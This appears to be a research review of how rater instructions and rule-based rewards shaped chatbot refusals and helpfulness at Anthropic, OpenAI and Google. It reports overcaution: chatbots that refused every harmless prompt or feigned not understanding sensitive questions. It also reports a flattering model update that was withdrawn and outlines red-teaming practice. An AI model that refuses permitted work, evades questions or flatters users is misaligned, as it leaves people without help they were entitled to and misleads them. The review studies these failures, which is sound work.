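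If 20 people supply 80% of a dataset, each contributes 4% of it on average, so one person's dislike of refusals could affect thousands of comparisons. In an anonymous survey of the larger group, 82% of the 115 respondents were white, 64% had at least a college degree, and none was under 25. Among the 28 respondents from the core group, 68% were white and none was over 54.

When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, the finished chatbot cited American law and public opinion. Bai and colleagues think this was probably because they had trained it in English with raters based in the US.

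### What Anthropic told them

Each rater held a written conversation with a chatbot. At every turn the chatbot offered two answers, and the conversation continued from the one the rater picked. On the helpfulness task, raters asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful and honest answer. On the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the chatbot into bad behavior, a practice called red teaming, and picked the more harmful answer. For training, Anthropic counted the less harmful answer as the better one.

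Suppose a helpfulness rater and a red-teamer each type in the shopkeeper's question, and the chatbot offers each of them a list of shoplifting methods and a refusal. Both pick the list, the red-teamer because it is the more harmful answer. The dataset then records the helpfulness rater's choice as a vote for the list and the red-teamer's choice as a vote for the refusal.

Bai and colleagues deliberately let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that many varied, intuitive judgments would be as valuable as a smaller set with stricter checks. Raters received especially little guidance on harm. They had to get the chatbot to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" things, and a later message to the core group included some tricks and a proposal to treat confident factual errors as harmful too.

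Helpfulness raters got longer, more detailed instructions, which warned against invented statistics and web links and asked for the kind of help a friend or an expert would give. The instructions also said that the chatbot should politely refuse to help with anything "highly inappropriate", so even the helpfulness data encourages some refusals. The researchers also talked to the core group daily on Slack, and their discussions of difficult cases there may have settled questions that the written instructions left open.

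Anthropic's researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons and agreed with the raters about 63% of the time. If chance agreement was 50%, that is a kappa of 0.26. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor compared with similar projects, though they suspect the sample was harder than the rest of the data. The labels are still difficult to predict. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models to tell the chosen answers from the rejected ones, and none reached an AUROC of 0.74 until the researchers added features such as length and signs of refusal.

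### Two kinds of conversation, one reward model

The first batch of data had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Later batches added 74,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on both kinds together.

Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on harmlessness comparisons did far worse than chance on the other kind, as the shopkeeper example would predict. Training on both kinds together worked better than this suggests, at least for large models. When the researchers gave harmlessness comparisons ten times the weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the largest, with 52 billion. They suggest that the reward model in effect first classifies the conversation and then applies the matching criterion. Siththaranjan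 and colleagues saw the same behavior when their first attempt to create a conflict failed.

Harmlessness is easier to achieve than helpfulness, because a chatbot can get a very good harmlessness score by recognizing a suspicious prompt and replying "I can't answer that." The policy therefore became over-optimized for harmlessness while its helpfulness could still improve a lot.

The red-teaming setup made this worse. Because raters always continued from the more harmful answer, conversations grew more harmful, and the data contained few examples of a good reply to a harmful request. The researchers wanted the chatbot to act something like a hostage negotiator, explaining what is wrong with a request and trying to talk the person out of it, but their data mostly showed what to avoid. They had tried asking raters to provoke the chatbot and then pick its least harmful answer, but raters found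 this confusing and made mistakes.

Once the policy had found the easy solution, little stopped it from relying on that solution. The penalty for drifting from the starting model, β in the earlier formula, had a weight of 0.001, so small that Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary. A penalty that weak does very little to preserve a minority's preferred answer.

### How the chatbot handled sensitive questions

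Many early versions gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they might recommend therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during tuning. They say that adjusting this balance can produce a chatbot that avoids nearly every sensitive topic or one that almost always engages. They give no refusal rates for these versions, so the size of the change is unknown.

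The researchers published sample answers from their best version of the chatbot. For each prompt, they generated 17 answers, ranked them with the reward model and published the middle one, which reduces the risk of cherry-picking. They left out empty answers, which occurred when the chatbot ended the conversation. Asked "What should I do if I don't want to live anymore?", the chatbot replied that it didn't understand the question and asked the user to clarify. It gave much the same reply to a user who asked why their aunt tied them to the radiator, and to one who asked whether Asians can be trusted. Asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, it replied that it had no insight into prison demographics.

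These answers are evasive, but the same chatbot told a woman whose husband hit her to leave and contact a shelter, and it gave sensible advice to someone who feared they had HIV. In the same appendix, Bai and colleagues show that when a user asked which essential oils to take for a kidney infection, it recommended oregano and clove and specified the number of drops. This may be because the red-teamers had written many prompts about suicide and race but few that invited bad medical advice. The researchers also hadn't expected raters to do much fact-checking, and a confident answer about oils can look helpful to a rater who doesn't check it.

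### An instruction for the tests

In December 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Constitutional AI* that Anthropic's earlier chatbot often refused controversial questions, and that an objectionable request could leave it giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. They state in the introduction that this happened because their raters had favored evasive answers to harmful prompts.

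Bai and colleagues are more cautious later in the paper, where they write that asking raters simply for the more harmless answer "likely produced a significant amount of data favoring evasiveness". They add in a footnote that having raters pick the more harmful answer may also have contributed. Their explanation is plausible, and they knew the data well, but they don't report how often raters chose an evasive answer over an equally harmless one that engaged with the request, which would settle whether the explanation is right. By April 2023, Anthropic had dropped the qualifications, writing in a policy memo that raters "often reward evasive responses to unethical requests" (Anthropic, 2023).

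Anthropic's new instruction to raters was to choose the more nuanced, open and thoughtful answer over the more evasive one if both were similarly harmless. It applied only when raters compared finished chatbots. The human harm labels that Anthropic used for training predated the instruction.

The raters compared several kinds of chatbot, including one trained only on the helpfulness data, one trained on the pooled data, and the constitutional chatbot, which had learned about harm from a language model's judgments. Anthropic converted the votes into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. A chatbot with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of comparisons.

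Under the new instruction, the gap in harmlessness between the helpful-only chatbot and the one trained on pooled data was much smaller than in April. The pooled chatbot's harmlessness score fell late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more evasive and that annotators chose its answers less often as a result. The constitutional chatbot scored highest on harmlessness with little loss of helpfulness, and the researchers describe it as "virtually never evasive".

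A second measure supports their reading of the pooled chatbot's decline. In separate work, raters had tried to get harmful content out of a single chatbot and scored their own success from 0 to 4. Anthropic trained a model to predict those scores and applied it to 256 answers to each of 64 red-teaming prompts. By this measure, the pooled chatbot became steadily less harmful during training, although its Elo score for harmlessness eventually fell. An evasive answer gives a red-teamer nothing harmful, so it gets a low score on the 0-to-4 scale, but under the new instruction it loses to a thoughtful answer. The same change in behavior therefore seems to have counted as an improvement on the 0-to-4 scale and as a fault under the new instruction. Bai and colleagues warn that people may use the 0-to-4 scale differently.

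### What else changed

The instruction can't explain why the constitutional chatbot stopped being evasive, because that chatbot wasn't trained on ratings from people who had received the instruction. Its training also differed in several other ways.

Anthropic started with a chatbot trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts written to provoke harm. One asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The chatbot suggested going when the store is busy and taking small items. Anthropic then had it criticize its own answer and rewrite it. The new version said that stealing is wrong and suggested food banks to anyone who couldn't afford groceries. The researchers repeated the criticism and rewriting up to four times per prompt, then trained a new model on the rewritten answers, which were rarely evasive.

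In the second stage, that model wrote pairs of answers, and another language model chose between them according to one of 16 written principles. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say." These labels replaced human judgments of harm, but people still provided the labels for helpfulness.

| | Chatbot trained on pooled human data | Constitutional chatbot |
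|---|---|---|
| Source of harm labels | Raters who picked the more harmful answer | Language model applying written principles |
| Comparisons about harm | About 44,000 in the April data | 182,831 |
| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Pretrained model | Model trained on its own rewritten answers |
| Source of helpfulness labels | Human raters | Human raters |
| Raters in the final tests | Told to prefer engagement | Told to prefer engagement |

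Comparing the April and December results is even harder. By December, Anthropic had improved its pretrained models, dropped an earlier training step, and moved its tests from workers on Mechanical Turk and Upwork to workers from another company, Surge AI. Some of the change in scores could therefore reflect the different workers as well as the different instruction.

The December results don't compare two chatbots whose training differed only in whether the raters who judged harm had the new instruction. They therefore support only the narrower conclusion that the instruction probably changed how raters ranked chatbots, while the rewritten answers and machine-made labels probably changed how the constitutional chatbot behaved. It is still reasonable to expect that human raters with better instructions could have produced a similar chatbot.

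Even after the raters were replaced, too much training made the constitutional chatbot harsh towards users or led it to end most of its replies to provocative prompts with phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help, as did making the labels less confident. When the labeling model reasoned step by step before choosing, it almost always gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and a chatbot trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got the best results by limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% preference corresponds to a score gap of 4.6 and a 60% preference to a gap of 0.4, so the limit greatly weakened the push towards any one type of answer.

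Anthropic later used the method for its commercial chatbot. *Claude's Constitution* describes the same two stages and stresses that the constitutional model Anthropic tested had received no human data on harmlessness. The company has also tried letting members of the public help write the principles.

### When principles conflict

Written principles also leave room for judgment, because two of them can favor different answers. A principle of helpfulness favors giving the shopkeeper the list, while one against assisting crime may favor a refusal. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compare a rater facing such a conflict to a judge, and use the legal term "discretion" for the freedom to decide which principle takes priority.

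They measured it in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged which answer better fitted each of 21 principles, one principle at a time, or that neither did. The researchers then sorted the pairs into three groups. In a consensus, at least one principle favors an answer and none favors the other. In a conflict, at least two principles favor different answers. In the remaining pairs, no principle favors either answer.

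The principles conflicted on only 15–20% of pairs, but raters also departed from them when the principles agreed. In HH-RLHF, raters chose against the consensus 28.9% of the time. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. A single principle is enough for a consensus, so the consensus can favor an answer just because it is more helpful, but Anthropic had told these raters to judge harm. The raters also never saw the 21 principles, and some of the disagreement must come from GPT-4o's mistakes.

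To find the raters' priorities, the researchers counted how often raters sided with one principle over another when the two conflicted. They then used the Bradley-Terry formula, with principles in place of answers, to give each principle a weight. If raters side with one principle in 70% of its conflicts with another, its weight should be about 0.85 higher. The HH-RLHF raters gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech came near the bottom. This ordering is consistent with a chatbot's claim that it didn't understand questions about race, although the data can't show that one caused the other.

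The researchers then trained reward models on the same labels and used them to tune two small language models. To compare the models' priorities with the raters', they calculated the share of principle pairs that the two ranked in opposite order. This share is 0% for identical rankings, about 50% for unrelated ones, and 100% for reversed ones.

| Model | Difference from raters, HH-RLHF | Difference from raters, PKU-SafeRLHF |
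|---|---|---|
| Reward model built on Llama 3 8B | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model built on Mistral 7B | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, before and after tuning | 69.0%, then 71.2% | 51.3%, then 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B, before and after tuning | 39.1%, then 43.9% | 42.3%, then 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 16.1% |

The reward models came fairly close to the raters' priorities, but tuning didn't bring the language models measurably closer, since the small increases are within the margin of error. This suggests that tuning a language model with a reward model that reflects its raters' priorities doesn't necessarily make the language model reflect them too.

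The evidence has a serious weakness, however. Buyl and colleagues showed the tuned models two finished answers and asked which was better, but didn't examine what the models wrote themselves. Tuning teaches a model to write answers that score well, and it could do so without making the model a better judge of other answers. The small models may also have been unable to do the task. Llama 3 went against the consensus in 66.1% of HH-RLHF pairs before tuning, while random choices would do so in about half. Mistral went against it in 8% of pairs in one dataset and 58.7% in the other. These erratic results suggest the models had trouble with the question format, so the raters' priorities may have influenced the models' own answers more than the table implies.

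### Two ratings for the same answers

PKU-SafeRLHF deals with one of these conflicts by asking raters which answer in each pair is more helpful and, separately, which is safer. A rater can mark the list as more helpful to the shopkeeper and the refusal as safer, without deciding which matters more. Anthropic had also separated the criteria, but by conversation, so each of its pairs got only one kind of label.

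That decision then falls to the developer. In the accompanying training method, Safe RLHF, one model scores helpfulness and another scores harm, which counts as a cost. The policy tries to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit that the developer sets. In practice, it maximizes

helpfulness − λ × cost

and the training program adjusts λ as it goes. If answers are too harmful on average, λ rises and safety counts for more. If they are comfortably within the limit, λ falls. Say the list scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for cost, and the refusal scores 0 for both. The policy then favors the list as long as λ is below 2. The same ratings can produce a permissive chatbot or a strict one, depending on the limit, and changing it doesn't require any new ratings.

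The method's developers found that raters agreed with each other more often on the separate questions than on a single overall one. They also found that their chatbot became both more helpful and less harmful over repeated rounds of training. The later rounds also added new data, so the improvement isn't due to the separate ratings alone.

PKU-SafeRLHF also records which answer raters preferred overall, so Buyl and colleagues could compare all three judgments. By the same measure as in the table, the priorities behind the overall preferences differed from those behind the helpfulness ratings by 25.6% and from those behind the safety ratings by 32.1%. Raters may therefore have leaned towards helpfulness when they had to give one verdict, though each figure has a margin of error of about four points. Asking about safety and helpfulness separately didn't clearly bring the labels closer to the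 21 principles, since raters went against the consensus in 14.0% of cases when judging safety, 20.0% when judging helpfulness and 14.4% when giving an overall preference.

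## OpenAI's move from labeler judgment to written rules

In its 2022 InstructGPT project, OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness first when judging training data and safety first in the final tests. Over the next three years, it shifted many decisions about balancing the two from labelers to written policies that language models apply. In OpenAI's published experiments, chatbots trained this way refused fewer harmless prompts than one tuned on human safety labels. But a person or a model still has to decide what kind of request each prompt is.

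### Who labeled InstructGPT's answers

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. They wanted people who would notice when an answer might hurt a particular group, but they couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so they used a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers, and wrote answers to delicate prompts. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers' flags and rankings, and an average grade of six out of seven for the written answers. Candidates also listed the cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

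Such a test favors people who already share the researchers' sense of what is sensitive. Even so, the labelers differed greatly from Anthropic's mostly white, American raters. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 53% described themselves as Southeast Asian and 32% as white. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35.

To find out whether the model had learned only this group's tastes, the researchers hired more labelers from the same two companies without giving them the screening test. The new labelers preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the original labelers. The researchers also divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices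 of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time.

These results are reassuring about ordinary requests but provide little evidence about refusals. The original labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, a margin large enough that strict and lenient people could easily agree on it. Only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts involved sensitive content. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the model does on prompts that divide people.

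Ouyang and colleagues changed the labelers' priorities between training and evaluation because they had put off the question of refusals. During training, labelers ranked helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since this was "what we really care about". A much more helpful answer could still win if it was only slightly more harmful and not about something high-stakes like medical advice. The shopkeeper's list of shoplifting methods would therefore probably beat a refusal under either set of instructions. But if a burglar asked how to break into a house, labelers would favor an explanation under the training instructions and a refusal under the evaluation instructions. Ouyang and colleagues thus graded the finished model by a standard that its training labels didn't follow, and they call its willingness to carry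 out harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation. They were also wary of training it to refuse, because it might start refusing innocuous requests.

OpenAI's researchers suspect that InstructGPT hedges partly because they told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several possible outcomes. The researchers didn't train a second model without that instruction, so their explanation is untested.

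### Vague instructions and a chatbot that refused everything

By the following year, OpenAI was training its models to refuse. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) said that underspecified instructions to labelers could lead a model to give advice on committing crimes, but also to refuse innocuous requests or hedge excessively. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version of GPT-4 replied that it couldn't help people obtain "illegal or harmful products". A later version suggested discount tobacco shops and duty-free stores, and warned about smoking at the start and end of its answer.

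OpenAI responded by having GPT-4 itself check answers against a written rubric. One example rubric had four categories: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (such as a rambling one), disallowed content, and a safe answer. During tuning, OpenAI rewarded refusals of harmful prompts and answers to safe ones. GPT-4 complied with requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but the two models differed in many other ways, so the rubric's share of the improvement is unknown.

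Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) reported in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that when OpenAI's raters ranked answers to users who brought up self-harm, some favored answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is useless to people in other countries. Correcting this kind of mistake often means relabeling the data.

A more serious failure occurred even though the raters were experienced and had detailed guidelines. For each prompt, they collected four answers from a model and scored each from 1 (disallowed content) to 7 (a perfect refusal of a harmful request). The first chatbot that OpenAI tuned on these scores refused every harmless prompt in the test set.

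The excessive refusals came from how OpenAI collected the data, not from what the raters wanted. OpenAI had told raters to collect varied answers, but it hadn't specified how many of the harmless prompts should include a refusal among the candidate answers, and only a third did. On the rest, raters had no refusal to rate poorly, so the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. The reward model scored refusals of harmless prompts almost as highly as helpful answers, so the chatbot could refuse everything and lose little reward. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but they were enough to make the chatbot much less useful.

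To repair the data, the researchers replaced one of the weaker answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The next chatbot no longer refused everything, even though no rater's opinion had changed. The researchers observed this effect in the fine-tuned chatbot itself, not just in a reward model.

Other developers decide how to treat refusals when they build their preference pairs. Nvidia's recipe for Nemotron 3 Nano marks over-refusals as the rejected answers. The source of the refusals can also matter. Training Index SLM, another recent model, on refusals written by people raised its refusal rate, but training it on refusals it had generated itself did not.

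### Turning a policy into a score

Mu and colleagues then replaced the human safety labels with rules. They began with a policy that assigns each kind of request one of three responses. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the chatbot can't help. A soft refusal, for users who mention self-harm, also acknowledges the person's emotional state. The chatbot should comply with all other requests, including some that only touch on a dangerous topic, such as a request to summarize a historical event.

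They broke each type of response down into simple statements that are either true or false of an answer, which they call propositions. Examples are that the answer contains a short apology, that it criticizes the user's morals, or that it provides at least part of what the user wanted. A language model, the grader, reads the answer and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The score used in tuning is

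total score = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where the helpfulness score comes from an ordinary reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness alone. Each φ is mostly one of the grader's probabilities, though a few combine several propositions into a category such as "ideal". Each w is a weight, and there are about 20 of them for each type of response.

To set the weights, the researchers had a language model write four answers to each prompt. For a request that called for a hard refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed ones, and an answer with the disallowed content. For every pair in which the policy ranks answer a above answer b, the loss to be minimized is

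max(0, 1 − (total score of a − total score of b))

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. If the helpfulness model gives the burglar's instructions a score of 2 and the refusal 0.5, the rules have to favor the refusal by at least 2.5 points to give it that lead. When the policy refuses a harmless prompt during tuning, the rules directly take points off the refusal, which avoids the earlier failure.

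The method still needed some human labels. The researchers marked which propositions were true of each of 518 answers and used these labels to refine the grader's instructions. The largest grader was right 93.6% of the time and the smallest only 43.8%. Chatbots tuned with a small grader also refused more harmless prompts.

For the main comparison, members of the research team judged answers from three chatbots to 283 harmless and 70 harmful prompts, without knowing which chatbot wrote each answer. The team also ran automatic tests on 198 harmless XSTest prompts and 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

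| Training data for safety | Harmless prompts refused, judged by people | Disallowed content, judged by people | XSTest prompts refused | Disallowed content, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 1.9% | 6.4% | 0.5% | 30.7% |
| Human labels, after the repair | 15.3% | 0% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| Rules | 3.0% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

The rules greatly reduced over-refusal, but the chatbot trained on human labels was safer. Mu and colleagues combine the two measures in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of answers without disallowed content and the share of harmless prompts not refused. The chatbot trained with rules scored 97.1, and the one trained on human labels scored 91.7. The F1 score gives both kinds of error equal weight, so a developer who considers one harmful answer much worse than one needless refusal might prefer the chatbot trained on human labels.

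A second experiment, on a smaller model, comes closer to isolating the effect of the rules. When the researchers added rules to the reward model trained on human safety labels, refusals of harmless prompts fell from about 25% to 8%, but the share of answers without disallowed content also fell, from 99.3% to 96.2%. At this size, the chatbot trained on human labels refused in the ideal style 94% of the time, compared with 77% for the one trained with rules alone.

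Each prompt needs a response type before any of these rules can apply. Human and automatic labels for the training prompts often differed. Human labelers agreed with 85% of the automatic labels for compliance and 90% of those for hard refusal. If the shopkeeper's question is one of the disputed prompts, the same list of methods can gain points under one label and lose them under the other.

OpenAI still uses human labels. The helpfulness model still rewards whatever raters like about an answer's tone, and rules against bad refusals don't protect against flattery, the fault that led the company to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025. While this work was under way, OpenAI (2024) published the first draft of its Model Spec, which was partly a guide for data labelers. The company has since consulted the public about what its rules should say. OpenAI says in *Improving Model Safety Behavior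 with Rule-Based Rewards* that it has used the method since the launch of GPT-4, but warns that handing safety checks to a model reduces human oversight and might amplify the model's biases.

### Grading what the answer contains

With rule-based rewards, the model still had to either refuse or comply. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show that this can work badly when the user's purpose is unclear. They asked OpenAI's o3 for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. o3 gave full specifications when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", although the information requested was the same.

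The training method they developed for GPT-5, called safe completion, judges the answer rather than the user's apparent intent. One reward model scores how well the answer complies with OpenAI's safety policy and another scores how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

An answer with a safety score of zero earns nothing, however helpful it is. With a sum, as in the earlier method, a large enough helpfulness score could make up for it. Helpfulness also includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer alternative. With invented scores, the shopkeeper's possible answers might compare as follows:

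| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for each shoplifting method | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Overview of common methods | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Refusal with advice on store security | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The overview earns the highest reward by a wide margin. But if a stricter policy cut its safety score to 0.4, its reward would fall to 0.32 and the refusal with advice would score highest. The method therefore allows a middle course between full compliance and outright refusal, and the written policy determines how permissive that course is.

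OpenAI also rewrote that policy. Its rules on crime used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and now depend on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The chatbot may, for instance, give a broad overview of the methods car thieves use. But it should refuse if the user openly states an intention to cause harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

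To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and a language model graded the answers. The safe-completion version broke the policy less often on prompts with an unclear purpose, and about as often on clearly harmless or malicious ones. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, it scored slightly higher on harmless and unclear prompts and more than a point higher on malicious ones.

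The scale explains much of that last gain, so it is less alarming than it sounds. A bare refusal scores 1 by definition, a response with safety education scores 2, and one that offers a suitable alternative can score 3. A model can therefore gain a point or more on malicious prompts just by refusing in a more useful way. The main results don't include refusal rates, so they don't show how many refusals turned into answers and how many only became more useful refusals.

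Yuan and colleagues also had people check the results. Three to five reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, compared the answers to each of 2,000 prompts, mostly about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version more helpful in 30%. For GPT-5 and o3, the safety figures were 90% and 85%, though those two models differ in much more than their safety training. OpenAI recruited the reviewers from people with a strong record on professional tasks, so it is doubtful that their judgments reflect how the general public sees safety, as OpenAI says they do. The judgments do show that the result holds among people who weren't following the company's rules.

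Some later work keeps a firm line between answering and refusing. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a way to steer a model so that it still refuses harmful requests but explains why and offers constructive alternatives. The developer changes the style of refusals while trying not to change when the model refuses.

### The same rules, read differently

If a written rule settled every case, it wouldn't matter who applied it. Lyu and Rahmani (2026) provide a way to check this in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a form about each prompt and each answer, recording the topic, whether the user wants a specific method or a list of steps, whether the request has an educational, historical or fictional framing, and whether the answer is a refusal. Eight fixed rules then turn the form into a verdict on each answer. From best to worst, the verdicts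 are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The answer with the better verdict becomes the preferred one in a training pair.

The shopkeeper's question could go four ways, depending on how the model fills in the form.

| Description of the question | Verdict on the list | Verdict on the refusal | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless topic | Helpful compliance | Unjustified refusal | List |
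| Illegal activity, asks for a method | Harmful compliance | Justified refusal | Refusal |
| Illegal activity, educational, no method | Helpful compliance | Unjustified refusal | List |
| Illegal activity, not educational, no method | No rule applies | No rule applies | None |

All four descriptions are defensible. The form lets someone who disagrees with a label find the entry responsible for it, which isn't possible when a rater or an LLM judge only reports a preference.

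Lyu and Rahmani then used DPO to tune Google's Gemma 4 12B on the resulting labels. For comparison, they had the same Llama model judge the answers directly, with the eight rules written out as sentences in its instructions. The judge ranked the answers in 443 of their 465 pairs, reversing the rule-based label in 93 of them, and called the rest ties. A third set of labels used the same rules but an earlier version of the form. Llama had filled in that version separately for each answer, so its description of the prompt could depend on the answer it was reading. Each figure below for a tuned model is an average over five training runs.

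| Labels used to tune Gemma | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 45.19% | 86.11% |
| Rules, one description per prompt | 40.47% | 85.01% |
| Rules, separate description for each answer | 44.61% | 85.07% |
| LLM judge | 45.58% | 84.76% |

The model tuned on rule-based labels refused 5.1 percentage points fewer harmless prompts than the one tuned on the judge's labels, with no detectable difference on toxic prompts. Most of this improvement came from a change in how Llama described the prompts, rather than from the rules. When Llama described the prompt separately for each answer, the model tuned on labels from the same rules did only about one point better than the one tuned on the judge's labels. In 291 of the 481 pairs that the researchers started with, Llama had described the same prompt differently depending on which answer came with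 it.

Changing the model that fills in the form also changes some of the labels. Of the 465 labels, 46 reversed when GLM-4.5-Air described the prompts, and 40 reversed when a large Mistral model did. Lyu and Rahmani didn't tune a chatbot on those labels, so the effect on refusals is unknown.

The experiment has other limits. It covers only one tuned model, and the rule-based labeler selected all the pairs, so the experiment didn't test pairs selected by the judge. The researchers designed the comparison with the judge after seeing their first results. They counted refusals by matching phrases in the first 400 characters of each answer, so they could have counted indirect refusals as helpful answers. The "harmless" prompts come from OR-Bench, where language models voted on which prompts were harmless. Most importantly for the question of human standards, no version of Gemma was trained on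 human labels of these pairs, so the results can't show whether rules work better than people's judgment.

To check some of the descriptions, six raters filled in the prompt section of the form for 200 prompts, and Lyu and Rahmani compared Llama's entries with the most common human answer. Llama found far too many requests for step-by-step instructions, marking 43 that the raters didn't see and missing none. It also declined to fill in the form for eight of the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. But the raters often disagreed among themselves. Their agreement by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.45 on whether a prompt asked for steps and 0.30 on whether it had an educational framing. A company that writes a rule for educational requests still has to decide whose idea of "educational" its grader should follow.

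## Reported rater instructions at Google, Apple and xAI

OpenAI has published much of its guidance on refusals, but most of what outsiders know about other companies' instructions to raters comes from leaked documents and raters who spoke to journalists. A leaked guideline can show that a company set or changed a standard, but not how the change affected the chatbot, because companies also change the model, its training data and its filters. The best before-and-after comparison is of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and the changes in its answers may be due more to edits to the system prompt than to anything raters did.

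### Google's rule on skipping prompts

Google hires raters for its Gemini chatbot through outsourcing companies such as Hitachi-owned GlobalLogic. The Nation (2025) cited an estimate that up to 12,000 people do AI work for Google across seven to ten contractors. In 2023, when the chatbot was still called Bard, Google told raters that they could grade some answers from what they already knew or a "quick web search". Bloomberg found that they sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*.

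Google used to tell Gemini raters to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Android Authority. Google withdrew that option in December 2024. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a specialized cardiology question, which a rater with no scientific training could previously skip but now had to rate. PhoneArena's *A new report alleges a change in Google's policies* adds that raters were to judge whatever part they understood and note that they lacked expertise. They could still skip a prompt if key information was missing or the content was potentially harmful.

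The new rule changes which raters vote on a question, even if Google hires nobody new. In an invented example, one rater in five knows some cardiology and picks the more accurate of two answers 90% of the time. The other raters pick it only 40% of the time, because the less accurate answer sounds more confident. The accurate answer gets 90% of the votes if only the knowledgeable raters vote, but 50% if everyone does, in which case the reward model learns nothing about accuracy from the pair. Google could use the raters' notes to discount uninformed votes, but it is not publicly known whether it does.

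For harmful content, the exception probably has the opposite effect, leaving the judging to a smaller, self-selected group. But some raters seem to have had little choice. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* reports that Rachel Sawyer, a "generalist rater", told the Guardian in 2025 that she had to work with distressing content without any warning. Other raters described tight deadlines and rapidly changing guidelines. One was under pressure to work faster while she edited answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists similar complaints from data workers in the US, including unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training.

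Google told the Guardian that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, its rater instructions resemble Anthropic's 2022 instruction against evasive answers, which affected the ranking of finished chatbots but not their training. But Google's statement does not rule out indirect influence. If a company releases whichever version its raters score highest, the raters still affect the product, even if the company never trains on their ratings.

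Public policies are too general to substitute for the raters' guidelines. For example, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids people to use its models to generate hate speech, but a rater also needs to know how to score an answer that repeats a slur to explain it.

### Apple's list of sensitive topics

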